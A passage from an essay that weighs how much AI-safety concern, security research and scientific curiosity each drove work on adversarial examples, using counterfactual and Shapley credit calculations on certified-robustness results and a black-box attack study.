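| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Each adds separately | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

When both motives are necessary, each gets counterfactual credit for all 100 papers, so the credits add up to 200. The Shapley value is 50 in every row, so it is a reasonable way to share out praise but a poor guide to what would have happened without one of the motives. A funder who wants to know whether a grant made a difference needs the counterfactual figure.

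For changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, Wong and Kolter's certificate guaranteed about 94% accuracy on handwritten digits, and the one from Raghunathan and colleagues guaranteed 65%. If we measure progress by the best guarantee available, Wong and Kolter's counterfactual credit is about 29 points, because the best guarantee would have been 65% without them. Raghunathan and colleagues get zero, since it would still have been 94% without their work.

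The Shapley values are (94 + 29) ÷ 2 = 61.5 points for Wong and Kolter and (65 + 0) ÷ 2 = 32.5 for the Stanford team. Both calculations leave out what the teams learned from each other and their later work, such as the Stanford team's tighter relaxation.

### The case for each motive

People concerned about advanced AI contributed early and original work. The Stanford certificate paper was among the first of its kind, and two of its three authors, Liang and Steinhardt, already had links to AI safety. The third, Raghunathan, was then a student. She later became a professor at Carnegie Mellon and kept working on robustness. Training people in this way can affect a field for decades, which a count of grants or papers doesn't measure.

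Some leading researchers also worked at labs with an interest in safety, but that is weaker evidence than it looks. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* lists Goodfellow's employer as OpenAI, which was then presenting adversarial examples as a safety problem, but according to a footnote he did the work while at Google.

The evidence against a large role for safety is strong. Safety funders arrived late or spent little, none of the twelve introductions mentions safety concerns, and other researchers were already working on the problem where safety funding seems to have mattered most. Steinhardt's two fellowships also suggest that some of the Stanford work could have gone ahead without safety money. Safety had more influence on which questions a few skilled people asked than on how many people entered the field.

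Security has a better claim to have shaped the research. Security researchers supplied the threat models, most of the early defenses and nearly all the important breaks. They also made the threat look real. In the black-box study, researchers attacked a network hosted by the company MetaMind without seeing its internals, and fooled it with 84.24% of their altered images. They then told MetaMind, Amazon and Google what they had done, as security researchers usually do when they find a flaw. Demonstrations like this gave others a reason to work on defenses, which they might not have had if adversarial examples had seemed to be only a puzzle about neural networks.

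Still, many of those others could have worked without the security motive. The influential papers by Athalye and colleagues and by Cohen and colleagues didn't need the threat of criminal attacks to justify studying robustness. If reviewers had never found security persuasive, machine-learning researchers could have presented many of the same experiments as work on reliability or generalization. Without the security researchers, the quality of the work would probably have suffered more than the quantity, because the field would have had more defenses that only appeared to work.

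The main argument for the importance of scientific interest is that it started the surge in research. Curiosity about what networks learn led to the discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks, and Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to explain them. Their fast attack let almost anyone with a neural network join the research.

Scientific interest explains less well why so many people kept building defenses. The early hope that adversarial training would improve accuracy on ordinary images mostly faded. People who only wanted to know why adversarial examples exist had little reason to propose another defense, unlike people who expected attackers. Some of this work would have continued without either motive, because researchers also wanted to publish and to beat a public score.
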